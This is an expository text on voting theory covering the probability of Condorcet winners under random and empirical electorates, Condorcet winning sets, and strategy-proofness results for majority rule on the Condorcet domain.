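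The result depends on the assumption that the density is concave. If voters form three equal, tight clusters at the corners of a triangle, then for any point, including the mean, two of the clusters will prefer some alternative, so two thirds of the voters will reject that point. A concave density excludes this kind of polarisation. It also excludes the normal distribution, but Caplin and Nalebuff extended the theorem in 1991 to a broader class of densities that includes it. Even under these assumptions, the mean voter's ideal point need not be a Condorcet winner, because a rival with 55 percent support would defeat it in an ordinary majority vote.

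## How often does a state have no Condorcet winner?

The restrictions in the previous section guarantee a Condorcet winner by ruling out some rankings. In a large electorate, nearly every possible ranking is held by a few voters, so these restrictions are rarely met exactly. Most states may still have a Condorcet winner. Researchers have estimated what share do, using probability models and real votes.

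### Impartial culture

The oldest model is impartial culture, in which each voter independently draws a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. With three voters and three alternatives, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely profiles. A cycle requires one voter with each of abc, bca and cab, or one with each of acb, bac and cba. There are six ways to assign either set to the three voters, so 12 of the 216 profiles, or 5.6 percent, have no Condorcet winner. All 12 are among the 48 profiles in which the voters have three different first choices, so the chance of a cycle is one in four when the first choices all differ.

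More voters make cycles somewhat more likely. To find the limit, consider the chance that a is the Condorcet winner. With an odd number of voters, a beats b with probability 1/2 and beats c with probability 1/2. If these two results were independent, a would win both votes a quarter of the time, the three alternatives together would produce a winner three quarters of the time, and the other quarter would be cycles. But a voter who ranks a first helps a in both votes, and one who ranks a last hurts a in both. Two thirds of the rankings are of these kinds, which gives the two margins a correlation of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. As the number of voters grows, the margins approach a normal distribution with that correlation, and the probability of a Condorcet winner approaches

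3/4 + (3/2π) arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.912.

Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari give a rigorous derivation in *Condorcet Winner Probabilities*. The limiting chance of no Condorcet winner is therefore about 8.8 percent. It rises quickly with the number of alternatives, as these percentages show. They follow from the probabilities that Harrison-Trainor (2020), in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, collects from earlier work.

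| Alternatives | No winner, 3 voters | No winner, 7 voters | No winner, limit for many voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 7.5% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 16.0% | 21.5% | 25.1% |
| 6 | 20.2% | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| 8 | 27.1% | 35.9% | 41.5% |

With ten alternatives the limit is 48.9 percent, and Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari prove that it approaches 100 percent as the number of alternatives grows. Jerry Kelly conjectured in 1974 that the pattern in the table has no exceptions. *Kelly's conjectures on Condorcet winner probabilities for odd electorates* (2026) proves this for odd numbers of voters, showing that adding two voters or one alternative always makes a Condorcet winner strictly less likely.

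### Why real electorates differ

Under impartial culture, all alternatives are equally popular on average, so every pairwise vote is close to a tie. Among a million voters, a typical margin is about a thousand votes, or a tenth of a percent. Real elections are seldom that close, and even a slight difference in popularity can make cycles rare. Suppose that each voter has the ranking abc with probability 17 percent and each of the other five rankings with probability 16.6 percent. Then a's expected share is 50.2 percent against both b and c, and b's is 50.2 percent against c. With a million voters, each expected margin is 4,000 votes, four times the typical random variation, so a cycle is very unlikely.

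A slight tilt can also make a cycle almost certain in a large enough electorate. If abc, bca and cab each have probability 17 percent and the other three rankings share the rest equally, each majority in the cycle has an expected share of about 50.3 percent. *An Implication of the k-option Condorcet jury mechanism* (2001) shows that, with three options, systematic departures from impartial culture send the probability of a cycle to zero or one as the electorate grows, more typically to zero. For three candidates and large electorates, Tsetlin and colleagues proved that impartial culture, often called the worst case, makes cycles most likely among distributions without a built-in majority cycle. Sauermann (2022) points out in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner among a large number* that, without this restriction, a Condorcet winner can be much less likely than under impartial culture.

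More realistic models give voters something in common. In the Mallows model, a voter is less likely to hold a ranking the more swaps of neighbouring alternatives separate it from a reference ranking. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (Caizergues, Durand and colleagues, 2025) notes that the probability that the top alternative in the reference ranking is the Condorcet winner then tends to one as the number of voters grows. The model suits a jury whose members all try to judge the same fact better than it suits voters whose interests conflict.

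Spatial models allow for conflict between voters, and one of them fitted best when Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann compared 12 models with data from three-candidate elections. In that model, the chance of a cycle was 5 percent with 100 voters, 0.5 percent with 1,000 and 0.06 percent with 10,000. Cycles are much rarer here than in the previous section's two-dimensional examples because voters choose among a few fixed candidates rather than all the points in the plane. Suppose that voters' ideal points are spread symmetrically around a centre. The line halfway between two candidates separates their supporters, and the side that contains the centre has more than half the voters. The candidate nearest the centre therefore beats all the others. A real electorate is never perfectly symmetric, so some point in the plane would beat this candidate, but probably no rival is at that point.

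### Evidence from ballots and surveys

*BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) has the largest recent count from ranked ballots, because it had to identify which elections had a Condorcet winner in order to test a new voting method. The American data consist of 510 public elections from 2004 to 2024 and 28 elections for officers of the American Psychological Association. The Scottish data cover council elections in 2012, 2017 and 2022, and the Australian data cover mayoral and state elections from 2015 to 2023. The paper also uses polls from a free online service where anyone can set up a ranked vote.

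| Data | Elections | Average candidates | Average voters | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scotland | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australia | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 0 |
| Internet polls | 22,309 | 9 | 33 | 5,884 (26.4%) |

The averages for internet polls cover only those with a Condorcet winner. The polls have more options than the elections, but they also have few voters. Todd and Volić require a strict win over every rival, so a tie can leave a poll without a winner. Under impartial culture, two given alternatives tie about 14 percent of the time among 34 voters and less than 1 percent of the time among 10,000. In an earlier set of 10,354 polls, Andrew Myers, who runs the service, found cycles in 17 percent of polls with at least 10 votes and 1.2 percent of those with at least 300.

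Both American cycles depended on a narrow margin. In a 2021 city council race in Minneapolis, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight of the voters who ranked Worlobah above Arab had reversed that order, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. In a 2022 school board race in Oakland, the smallest margin in the cycle was 46 votes.

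With margins like these, the treatment of incomplete ballots can matter. In describing their data, Todd and Volić give no rule for candidates that a voter left unranked. A common convention counts a ranked candidate as preferred to an unranked one and ignores the ballot in a vote between two unranked candidates. Suppose two voters list only a, one has the ranking acb, four have bca and two have cab. Then a beats b by five to four, b beats c by four to three, and c beats a by six to three, which is a cycle. But if the two voters who listed only a would have put c second, like the other voter who ranks a first, then c beats b by five to four and is the Condorcet winner. In *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?*, McCune and Wilson (2026) analyse Australian, Scottish and American ballots twice, once as cast and once after filling in single-candidate ballots by proportional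 completion. They study instant-runoff voting, but the same check would be useful in counts of cycles.

Surveys avoid some of these problems. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used post-election surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, in which some 424,000 respondents rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. They turned the ratings into rankings, allowing ties, and placed unrated options last. Only the 2011 presidential election in Peru had a cycle, and the cycle disappeared when they weighted respondents to correct for under-represented groups. Replacing missing ratings with the median rating did not materially change the frequency of cycles.

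Their Dutch example from 2017 shows why close votes need not make a cycle likely. The party D66 beat the conservative VVD by only 15 respondents out of 938, and the VVD beat GroenLinks by eight. D66 also beat GroenLinks, so a cycle could arise if the first two results were both reversed. Only 50 respondents ranked GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 third, which is the one ranking that contributes fully to both reversals. To produce the cycle, sampling error would have to add many people with this unusual ranking and few with any other.

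Other researchers have found that Condorcet winners are missing more often. In a 2014 survey of the literature, Adrian Van Deemen counted 25 cycles in 265 elections, or 9.4 percent, though people are more likely to write about an election if it has a cycle. Barbaro and Kurella also cite work by Desai and Kalandrakis on 196 parliamentary elections. All of these had a weak Condorcet winner among the parties, but most had no strict one, so the Condorcet function would be undefined for most of them.

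The ballot counts probably make cycles look rarer than they are in contested elections. A candidate with more than half of the first choices is always the Condorcet winner, and two candidates cannot form a cycle. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) reports a Condorcet winner in 419 of 421 elections, but the data include two-candidate races, and in 91 percent of the elections five versions of the Borda count all pick the same candidate. If only a tenth of Todd and Volić's 538 American elections had three serious candidates, their two cycles would be almost 4 percent of the elections where a cycle was a real possibility. Ballots may also differ from voters' true rankings, since most of these elections used instant-runoff voting or the single transferable vote, which both give some voters reasons to misreport.

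### Rare states and incentives

A planner can reasonably assume that nearly every state has a Condorcet winner in elections with a handful of candidates and thousands of voters. The evidence supports this assumption much less for a committee of five, or for a legislature that can amend a budget in any direction.

The Center for Effective Government at the University of Chicago concludes from the empirical record that a fallback rule for cycles would rarely be used. The inference is sound if voters report their true rankings. But voters who know the fallback rule may try to trigger it, and false reports can produce a cyclic profile such as Z even if it never occurs as a true state. Brandt and colleagues consider an odd number of voters and a planner who adds some profiles without a Condorcet winner to the full Condorcet domain, keeping it suitably connected by swaps of neighbouring alternatives.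 They show that the only strategy-proof rules that let every alternative win for certain in some profile are then random dictatorships, which choose a voter by a fixed lottery and adopt that voter's favourite. This result holds however unlikely the added profiles are.

### Condorcet winning sets

Some states have no Condorcet winner, but every state has a small set of alternatives that meets a weaker condition. A set S of alternatives is a Condorcet winning set if, for every alternative x outside S, fewer than half of the voters prefer x to every member of S. Each voter compares x with their own favourite in S, so different members can satisfy different voters. A set with one member is a Condorcet winning set exactly when that member is the Condorcet winner. In state Z, {a, b} is a Condorcet winning set because only voter 3 prefers c to both a and b.

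Edith Elkind, Jérôme Lang and Abdallah Saffidine introduced the idea in 2011. They found an election in which no two alternatives suffice, and showed that the number needed grows at most logarithmically with the number of alternatives. For an odd number of voters, this follows because some alternative beats at least half of the others, so one can add it to the set, discard everything it beats and repeat with what remains. *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (Charikar, Lassota and colleagues, 2024) proved that six alternatives are enough for any number of voters and alternatives. *A Few Good Choices* (Song, Nguyen and Lin, 2025) reduced this to five in a proof published in 2026.

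Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2026), in *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority*, give a shorter version. Take a lottery D over the alternatives, and let a voter's score for x be the probability that the voter prefers x to a random draw from D. The proof has three steps:

1. For any threshold t between 0 and 1, some lottery D gives every alternative a score above t from at most a share 1 − t of the voters. This follows from a fixed-point theorem.
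2. Say that an alternative b covers a voter if everything the voter prefers to b has a score above t. A random draw from D covers any given voter with probability at least 1 − t, so k independent draws all fail to cover that voter with probability at most t^k. Some set S of at most k alternatives therefore leaves at most a share t^k of the voters uncovered.
3. A voter who prefers x to everything in S is either uncovered or gives x a score above t. The share of such voters is at most 1 − t + t^k.

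For k = 5, the best choice is t ≈ 0.669, which gives a bound of 46.5 percent, less than half. For k = 4, the lowest possible bound is 52.8 percent, so this argument does not show that four alternatives suffice.

*The Condorcet Dimension of Metric Spaces* (2024) conjectures that three alternatives are always enough. Zilberstein, Martins and Berker (2026), in *MILP the Gap*, confirmed this by computer for elections with fewer than nine alternatives and any number of voters. As of October 2026, nobody knew whether three or four suffice in general.

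The theorem covers every state, but it replaces a single winner with a committee. A committee works as a shortlist, but not for choosing one mayor or tax rate. Zilberstein and colleagues give an example with six voters and six alternatives. The first voter's ranking is abcdef, and each later voter's ranking moves the previous voter's top alternative to the end, so the next two are bcdefa and cdefab. The set {a, d} is a Condorcet winning set, since at most two voters prefer any other alternative to both. But if the planner picks a, five of the six voters prefer f, and if she picks d, five prefer c. A Condorcet winning set can also leave out the Condorcet winner. In state A the winner is a, yet {b, c} qualifies because only voter 1 prefers a to both b and c.

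## Can voters gain by lying if every possible profile has a Condorcet winner?

Suppose a planner asks every voter for a ranking and picks the Condorcet winner of the reported profile. If the true profile has a Condorcet winner, and voters can only report profiles that also have one, then no voter or coordinated group of voters can gain by lying. The proof is short and works for any number of voters and alternatives.

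### Why no coalition can gain

If every possible profile has a Condorcet winner and that winner is always chosen, no coalition can lie in a way that benefits all its members. Let x be the Condorcet winner of the true profile, and suppose a coalition reports false rankings that make y the Condorcet winner instead, while everyone else is honest. If every member preferred y to x, their honest rankings would already give y all of their votes against x, so lying could only move votes from y to x. The margin m(x, y) was positive under honest reports and could not fall, so x would still beat y, and y could not be the Condorcet winner.

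Campbell and Kelly call this the folk theorem. It also shows that if a coalition's false reports change the winner from x to y, at least one member who prefers x to y reported the opposite and is worse off as a result.

For example, the members of the five-member council that chose among the tax rates a to e had the rankings abcde, abcde, cbdae, dcbea and edcba, and c was the Condorcet winner. Members 4 and 5 both prefer d to c, but d already has their votes against c and needs a third. If member 4 tries to hurt c by ranking it last and reports dbeac, a and b each beat c by three votes to two. Since b also beats every other rate, the new winner is b, which member 4 likes less than c.

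The argument still holds if the planner shrinks the family of possible profiles, because this only removes some true profiles and some possible lies. The Condorcet function is therefore strategy-proof on every subset of the full Condorcet domain, including any family of single-peaked profiles with an odd number of voters.

But the argument requires both the true profile and the reported profile to have a Condorcet winner. In state A, voter 2 can create the cycle Z by reporting bca. The argument still shows that a beats b in the reported profile, but this no longer determines the outcome, because a loses to c.

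A planner who knows an acyclic set containing everyone's true ranking can enforce the condition by rejecting ballots outside that set. She cannot check ballots one by one on the full Condorcet domain, because it is not a product of individual ballot sets. Campbell and Kelly acknowledge that this limits their results.

### Dictatorship is the only rival

Campbell and Kelly proved in 2003 that, with an odd number of voters and a finite list of at least three alternatives, only two kinds of rule on the full Condorcet domain are strategy-proof and let every alternative win in some profile. These are the Condorcet function and dictatorships, which always pick one particular voter's favourite. The theorem assumes only that no individual voter can gain by lying, but coalitions cannot gain under these rules either. For the Condorcet function this follows from the folk theorem, and for a dictatorship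 it is obvious.

The proof first shows that if all voters rank x first, the rule picks x. Some profile makes x the outcome, and the proof changes its rankings, one voter at a time, to put x first. If one of these changes made x lose, a voter whose true ranking was the new one could restore x by reporting the old one, so x must remain the outcome. Each profile along the way must also have a Condorcet winner. If the original profile has another Condorcet winner, y, the voters who prefer x to y change first, and each voter's new ranking has x first and y second. Then y is the Condorcet winner while fewer than half of the voters have changed, and x is the Condorcet winner once a majority have. If the number of voters is odd, no tie occurs in between.

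The second step shows that x wins whenever a majority ranks it first, unless the rule is a dictatorship. Suppose that x always wins with k or more first places but loses in some profile with k − 1, which is still a majority. Campbell and Kelly fix suitable rankings with x first for those k − 1 voters and let the remaining voters report anything. x is the Condorcet winner in every resulting profile, so all these profiles are in the domain. The remaining voters can make any alternative win. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem says that only dictatorships are strategy-proof when at least three alternatives can win and voters can report any rankings, so one of these voters must be a dictator in these profiles. Campbell and Kelly then extend this voter's power to the whole domain.

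The third step covers Condorcet winners with fewer first places, such as a in state A. If a non-dictatorial rule picked b there, voter 3 could report acb instead of the true ranking cab. Two of the three voters would then rank a first, so a would win by the second step. Voter 3 prefers this because a is above b in the true ranking. If the rule picked c, voter 2 could make a win by reporting abc. In general, if the rule picks y instead of the Condorcet winner x, some voter prefers x to y without ranking x first. This voter can move x to the top. Repeating this eventually produces a profile in which a majority ranks x first, where x wins by the second step.

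The theorem was correct, but its original proof contained an error, which Campbell and Kelly (2016) fixed in *Correction to “A Strategy-proofness Characterization of Majority Rule”*.

Dictatorship is no longer strategy-proof if voters need not have a favourite. With infinitely many alternatives, a voter's ranking can have no top alternative, and the profile can still have a Condorcet winner if the other voters agree. A dictator with such a ranking prefers some other alternative to whatever the rule picks, and could get it by reporting it as a favourite. The same happens if the domain includes voters whose preferences cycle at the top. Campbell and Kelly prove that the Condorcet function is the only strategy-proof rule in both cases, again for an odd number of voters and assuming that every alternative can win.

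### When the number of voters is even

With two voters, an alternative has a strict majority over every other only if both voters rank it first. The full Condorcet domain therefore consists of the profiles in which the two voters have the same favourite, and neither voter can report a different favourite without leaving the domain. The rule that always picks voter 1's second choice is strategy-proof on this domain. Voter 1 cannot get their first choice with any admissible report, so they do best by reporting honestly, and voter 2's report makes no difference. The rule is not a dictatorship and every alternative can win, but it never picks the Condorcet winner.

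A similar problem arises with any even number of voters. Margins are then even, so a Condorcet winner x beats every rival by at least two. One voter can change a margin by at most two, which can create a tie but cannot make a rival beat x. A single voter therefore cannot turn a profile with winner x into one with winner y. The domain splits into separate parts, one for each winner, and individual strategy-proofness does not restrict how a rule's choices in one part relate to its choices in another. For example, a rule could pick b when a is the Condorcet winner, a when b is, and the Condorcet winner otherwise. No voter can gain by lying under this rule, because no voter acting alone can change the outcome.

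Two voters acting together can manipulate this rule. If three of four voters rank the alternatives abc and the fourth ranks them bac, a is the Condorcet winner but the rule picks b. If two of the first three report bac instead, b becomes the Condorcet winner and the rule picks a, which they prefer. Campbell and Kelly showed in 2003 that, for even numbers of voters, the Condorcet function is the only non-dictatorial rule on the domain that neither individuals nor pairs can manipulate. They did not know whether the condition on pairs was necessary for four or more voters. *Parity dependence of a majority rule characterization on the Condorcet domain* (Merrill, 2011) showed that the original theorem is false for even numbers of voters and gave a counterpart for that case.

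Another way to exclude these rules is to require equal treatment of voters and of alternatives. A rule is anonymous if exchanging rankings among the voters never changes the outcome, and neutral if renaming the alternatives renames the outcome in the same way. Picking voter 1's second choice is not anonymous, and exchanging a and b while leaving c alone is not neutral. In 2015 Campbell and Kelly proved that with at least three voters and at least four alternatives, the Condorcet function is the only strategy-proof rule on the full Condorcet domain that is both anonymous and neutral. The result holds for odd and even numbers of voters. They left open the case of three alternatives when the number of voters is a multiple of four. Powers and Wells proved the result for that case in *Another strategy-proofness characterization of majority rule* (2023).

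### Rules that use lotteries

Brandt and colleagues show in their 2023 paper on this domain that letting rules use chance adds very little to the set of strategy-proof rules. They study rules that assign a lottery over the alternatives to each profile. They call such a rule strategy-proof if honesty maximises a voter's expected utility for every utility function that fits the voter's ranking. Equivalently, for any position in the ranking, no lie raises the probability of an outcome at or above that position.

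Suppose the number of voters is odd and at least three, and every alternative wins for certain in some profile. A rule on the full Condorcet domain is then strategy-proof exactly when it puts a fixed weight v on the Condorcet winner and a fixed weight on each voter's favourite, with no negative weights and a total of 1. An alternative's probability of winning is the sum of the weights on it. If v is 0.7 and each of three voters has weight 0.1, then in state A the probability is 0.8 for a and 0.1 each for b and c. The planner could run any of these rules by using the weights as probabilities to draw either the Condorcet function or a dictator, and then applying the one drawn. Only the rule with v = 1 gives no weight to dictators.

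The proof uses two consequences of strategy-proofness. If a voter swaps two neighbouring alternatives in their ranking, the probabilities of all other alternatives must stay the same, and the alternative that moves up must not become less likely. State A shows why v cannot be negative. If voter 3 reports cba instead of cab, the Condorcet winner changes from a to b. This moves the probability v from a to b and leaves the rest of the lottery unchanged. Voter 3 prefers a to b, so they would gain from the lie if v were negative.

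With an even number of voters, one voter cannot change the Condorcet winner, so this argument fails. For three alternatives and n voters, Brandt and colleagues give a strategy-proof rule that gives each voter weight 1/(n − 1) and the Condorcet function weight −1/(n − 1). If three of four voters rank a first and one ranks b first, the negative weight on the Condorcet winner reduces a's probability of winning to 2/3, from the 3/4 it would have if the rule chose the first choice of a randomly drawn voter.

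Brandt and colleagues restore the result for even numbers of voters by adding a fictitious voter with a fixed ranking, as in the earlier discussion of single-peaked preferences. The new domain contains every profile that has a Condorcet winner once this voter is included. It includes the full Condorcet domain, because the extra voter can break ties but cannot reverse a majority. On the new domain, the strategy-proof rules that let every alternative win with certainty in some profile are exactly the mixtures of dictatorships and the rule that picks the enlarged electorate's Condorcet winner.

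If the domain includes every profile with a weak Condorcet winner, a planner who picks such a winner can give voters a reason to lie. Suppose four voters have the rankings bac, abc, cab and cba, and the planner picks the weak Condorcet winner that comes first in the alphabet. Every pairwise vote is a tie, so the planner picks a. If the first voter reports bca instead, c beats a by three to one while b still ties with both, so the planner picks b, the first voter's favourite. Adding a fictitious voter with the ranking abc would turn this reported profile into a cycle, so the smaller domain of Brandt and colleagues excludes it. They show that if the domain contains all profiles with a weak Condorcet winner, only random dictatorships remain.

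Mixtures are also vulnerable to coalitions. Suppose two voters have bac and the third has cab, and the rule picks b unless a lottery makes the third voter the dictator. All three voters rank a second. If they all report a as their favourite, a wins for certain. Voters who strongly dislike their last choice would all prefer this to the lottery that results from honest reports. Brandt and colleagues require that every coalition have at least one member who would not gain, whatever utilities are consistent with that member's ranking. On the full Condorcet domain, only dictatorships and the Condorcet function satisfy this, whether the number of voters is odd or even.

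### Adding profiles to the domain

These lotteries can no longer put any weight on the Condorcet function once the domain includes a suitable profile without a Condorcet winner. Adding state Z to the full Condorcet domain for three voters and three alternatives shows why. On the original profiles, the rule must still be a mixture, with weight v on the Condorcet function and weights w1, w2 and w3 on the voters.

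In Z, the rankings are abc, bca and cab. If voter 2 swaps b and c, the reported ranking becomes cba, and c becomes the Condorcet winner because two voters now rank it first. The swap does not involve a, so a's probability cannot change. After the swap only voter 1 ranks a first, so a's probability is w1. If voter 3 instead swaps c and a in Z, a becomes the winner, and the same reasoning gives b a probability of w2. If voter 1 instead swaps a and b, b becomes the winner, and c's probability is w3. The three probabilities in Z sum to 1, so w1 + w2 + w3 = 1. The Condorcet function therefore gets no weight, even in the profiles that have a Condorcet winner.

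For odd numbers of voters, the general result covers every larger domain that is connected, meaning that any profile can be turned into any other by swapping neighbouring alternatives one pair at a time without leaving the domain. Also, if each voter has the same alternatives above x in both profiles, at least one such path between them must never move x. For even numbers, the same result holds for connected domains larger than the one with the fictitious voter.

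The condition matters because adding some profiles preserves individual strategy-proofness. Suppose there are nine voters, and three hold each of the rankings abc, bca and cab. Then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by six to three, so one voter cannot reverse any of these majorities. If the planner adds only this profile to the full Condorcet domain, no single voter can move between it and a profile with a Condorcet winner, so the planner can assign it any outcome.

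Coalitions can still exploit such an addition. If the planner assigns a to the added profile, the six voters who prefer c to a can all report c as their favourite, making c the Condorcet winner. Brandt and colleagues prove that, for an odd number of voters, dictatorship is the only coalition-proof rule on any domain larger than the full Condorcet domain, provided that every alternative can win for certain. This result requires no assumption about connections between profiles.

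### Median rules on smaller domains

When the domain shrinks, the Condorcet function stays strategy-proof, but other rules become strategy-proof too because voters have fewer lies available. Hervé Moulin's 1980 work on single-peaked preferences gives the best-known examples. The planner knows the axis and asks n voters for their peaks. She then adds n − 1 fixed peaks, often called phantom voters, and picks the median of all 2n − 1 peaks. With an odd number of real voters and half the phantoms at each end of the axis, the phantoms cancel out and the outcome is the real voters' median peak, which is the Condorcet winner. With all the phantoms at the left end, the outcome is the leftmost real peak.

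All of these rules are strategy-proof. A voter whose peak is to the left of the outcome can move the outcome only further right, by reporting a peak to the right of it, and this makes the voter worse off. The same holds with left and right swapped. In the council, the leftmost-peak rule picks the tax rate a even though three of the five members prefer c. So a planner who knows that preferences are single-peaked cannot justify choosing the median of the real peaks by strategy-proofness alone.

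On the full Condorcet domain, a voter can sometimes gain by lying under the leftmost-peak rule. Campbell and Kelly give an example with three alternatives on the axis a, b, c. Voters 1 and 2 rank b first, and voter 3 has the ranking cab, which is not single-peaked on this axis. The leftmost of the three favourites is b. If voter 3 reports abc, the leftmost favourite becomes a, which voter 3 prefers to b. Both profiles are in the domain because two of the three voters rank b first, which makes b the Condorcet winner.

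Ignoring some of the voters can also give a strategy-proof rule on a suitable domain. For example, the planner can let voters 1, 2 and 3 of a group of five decide by majority, as long as those three always have a Condorcet winner. But the full Condorcet domain for five voters also includes profiles in which voters 1, 2 and 3 have the rankings abc, bca and cab, while voters 4 and 5 rank c first. The whole group then has a Condorcet winner, c, but the three decisive voters do not. Campbell and Kelly's theorem implies that no extension of the rule to the full domain is strategy-proof. They also asked whether, if a domain has exactly one non-dictatorial strategy-proof rule under which every alternative can win, that rule must be majority rule among some of the voters.

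### Majority rule on acyclic sets

Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule*, use additional axioms to single out majority rule on these smaller domains. They let all voters draw their rankings from the same set, and they let the list of candidates on the ballot vary. Besides strategy-proofness for coalitions, they require the following:

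- Pareto: a candidate does not win if everyone prefers another one on the ballot.
- Anonymity and neutrality, as above.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if x wins, x still wins after some of the losing candidates drop out.
- Decisiveness: ties and random outcomes occur only by coincidence.

If the electorate is treated as a continuum, only the share of voters with each ranking matters and exact ties are negligible, so it no longer matters whether the number of voters is odd or even. Merrill's *Strategy-Proofness on the Condorcet Domain* describes this as an approximation for large electorates that leaves the exact case of an even number of voters unsolved.

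Majority rule, which picks the Condorcet winner from each ballot, satisfies all of these axioms exactly when the set of rankings is acyclic. Dasgupta and Maskin also prove that any rule that satisfies the axioms on some set of rankings must be majority rule there. The proof starts with a ballot that contains only x and y. Suppose that 60 percent of voters prefer x but the rule picks y. By anonymity and neutrality, it must then pick x when 60 percent prefer y. In the second case, a third of y's supporters, or 20 percent of the electorate, can pretend to prefer x. Then 60 percent of voters report that they prefer x, so the rule picks y, which the liars prefer.

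Independence extends the result to elections with more than two candidates. If y won such an election even though a majority preferred x to y, y would also have to win after everyone except x and y dropped out. That is impossible, because the candidate preferred by a majority wins every two-candidate election.

A manipulation that needs a fifth of the electorate to coordinate may seem far-fetched, so Dasgupta and Maskin prove the theorem again for coalitions of any size above zero. If x has 50.5 percent support and still loses, a coalition of 1 percent is enough for the manipulation above, so the rule must choose x when a narrow majority prefers it. The rule must then also choose x when the majority is slightly larger, because otherwise a few of x's supporters could make x win by pretending to prefer y. Repeating this step covers majorities of every size. With finitely many voters, a single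 voter is enough for this part of the argument.

The axioms exclude the leftmost-peak rule because it is not neutral. Between two candidates, it picks the one on the left unless every voter prefers the other. Strategy-proofness and decisiveness together also exclude rules that use grades. A voter who thinks two candidates deserve 8 and 7 out of 10 would do better to give them 10 and 1.

Independence is the most controversial of the axioms. *Elections and Strategic Voting* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2019) drops it for three candidates. If every candidate is in the middle of some allowed ranking, a rule that satisfies the remaining axioms must be either majority rule or the Borda count, which here gives two points for each first place and one for each second place.

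The Borda count is strategy-proof if the allowed rankings are abc, bca and cab. If a voter with the ranking abc reports bca, a loses two points and b and c gain one each. If the voter reports cab, a and b lose one point each and c gains two. Neither lie can help the voter, because neither improves a's score relative to b's or c's, or b's relative to c's. By symmetry, the same is true for the other two rankings. If three voters have abc and two have bca, the Borda count picks b with seven points to a's six, although a is the Condorcet winner. These three rankings can form a majority cycle, so majority rule does not satisfy the axioms on this set.

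Several other characterisations do not assume strategy-proofness. Horan and Osborne, with Remzi Sanver, keep anonymity, neutrality and the same version of independence, and add positive responsiveness. This condition requires that if x and y are tied winners and one voter moves x above y, then x still wins and y no longer does. On problems with a strict Condorcet winner, only the rule that picks that winner satisfies all four conditions.

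Barberà, Berga and colleagues (2024), in *Condorcet consistency and pairwise justifiability under variable agendas*, study rules under which the outcome can change from x to y, when both are available before and after, only if some alternative has risen relative to x in some voter's preferences. On the full Condorcet domain, the anonymous and neutral rules that satisfy this condition are exactly those that pick the Condorcet winner. The result holds for any number of voters and allows them to be indifferent between alternatives.

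The two conditions in *Global Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, State-Salient Decision Rules* (Lahiri, 2023) allow a shorter proof. The first is that if x wins and y does not, y cannot win in any other profile where every voter ranks x and y in the same order. The second is that if the same two alternatives fill the first two places in every ranking, the one that the majority prefers must win. If a rule satisfying both conditions picked y when x was the Condorcet winner, we could move x and y to the top of every ranking without changing their order. The second condition would make x win this new profile, so the first condition rules out y as the winner of the original one. Lahiri interprets the model as a single person whose ranking depends on an uncertain future, with equally likely possibilities taking the place of voters.

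### Coalitions that report outside the domain

So far, we have assumed that voters can lie only within the domain. Dasgupta and Maskin think this assumption is reasonable in some settings. For example, suppose a community chooses the level of a public good, and every citizen pays the same share of its cost. Under standard assumptions, preferences over levels are single-peaked. The planner can ask each citizen for a level and choose the median, so citizens cannot report a ranking that is not single-peaked. In a presidential election, however, the planner is unlikely to know which rankings to forbid.

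Dasgupta and Maskin still assume that the true rankings come from an acyclic set, but let coalitions report any rankings. If the reports have no single Condorcet winner, the planner draws one alternative at random from the top cycle, with equal probabilities. They prove that no coalition can then guarantee that all its members do better. Let x be the true Condorcet winner. If x is not the Condorcet winner of the reported profile, then some alternative y that might be chosen has at least half of the reported votes against x. If every member of the coalition truly preferred y to x, their lies could not have added to y's support, so y would also have had at least half of the votes when everyone was honest. This is impossible because x beats y in the true profile, so at least one member does not prefer y to x.

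The theorem assumes that a voter will not lie if doing so might lead to a worse outcome. In state A, where a is the Condorcet winner, voter 2 has the ranking bac and can create the cycle Z by reporting bca. The draw then gives a, b and c a probability of one third each. Under Dasgupta and Maskin's definition, voter 2 does not gain, because c might win. But suppose voter 2 maximises expected utility and assigns a utility of 1 to b, 0.3 to a and 0 to c. Voter 2 then gains by lying, because the draw has an expected utility of about 0.43, compared with 0.3 for the honest outcome.

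## What changes when a false report can produce a profile without a Condorcet winner?

A mechanism that asks three voters to rank three alternatives needs an outcome for each of the 216 possible combinations of ballots. Twelve of these produce a majority cycle, and the Condorcet function gives no outcome for them. The planner has to choose outcomes for these twelve even if she is certain that no true state is cyclic, because voters can create a cycle by lying.

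### No outcome at Z is safe

States A, B and C have Condorcet winners a, b and c respectively, and each differs from the cyclic profile Z (abc, bca, cab) in only one voter's ranking. Suppose the planner picks the Condorcet winner whenever the ballots have one. The table shows what follows from each outcome she could choose when the ballots are those in Z.

| Outcome at Z | True state | Who gains by lying | True ranking | False report | Honest outcome | Outcome after the lie |
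|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | C | voter 1 | acb | abc | c | a |
| b | A | voter 2 | bac | bca | a | b |
| c | B | voter 3 | cba | cab | b | c |

In every row, the liar gets their first choice instead of their second. The planner can decide which voter gains by lying, and in which state, but some voter always does. Each of the other 11 cyclic profiles likewise makes exactly one neighbouring profile with a Condorcet winner manipulable by a single voter, whatever outcome she assigns to it. The total is therefore always 12 of the 204 profiles with a Condorcet winner, or about 6 percent.

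Changing the ballot does not help if the planner wants each voter to have an action that is best whatever the others do. Suppose voter 1 has such an action for the ranking abc, voter 2 for bca and voter 3 for cab. Together these actions produce some outcome, and the table applies to that outcome once "false report" is replaced by "the action meant for another ranking".

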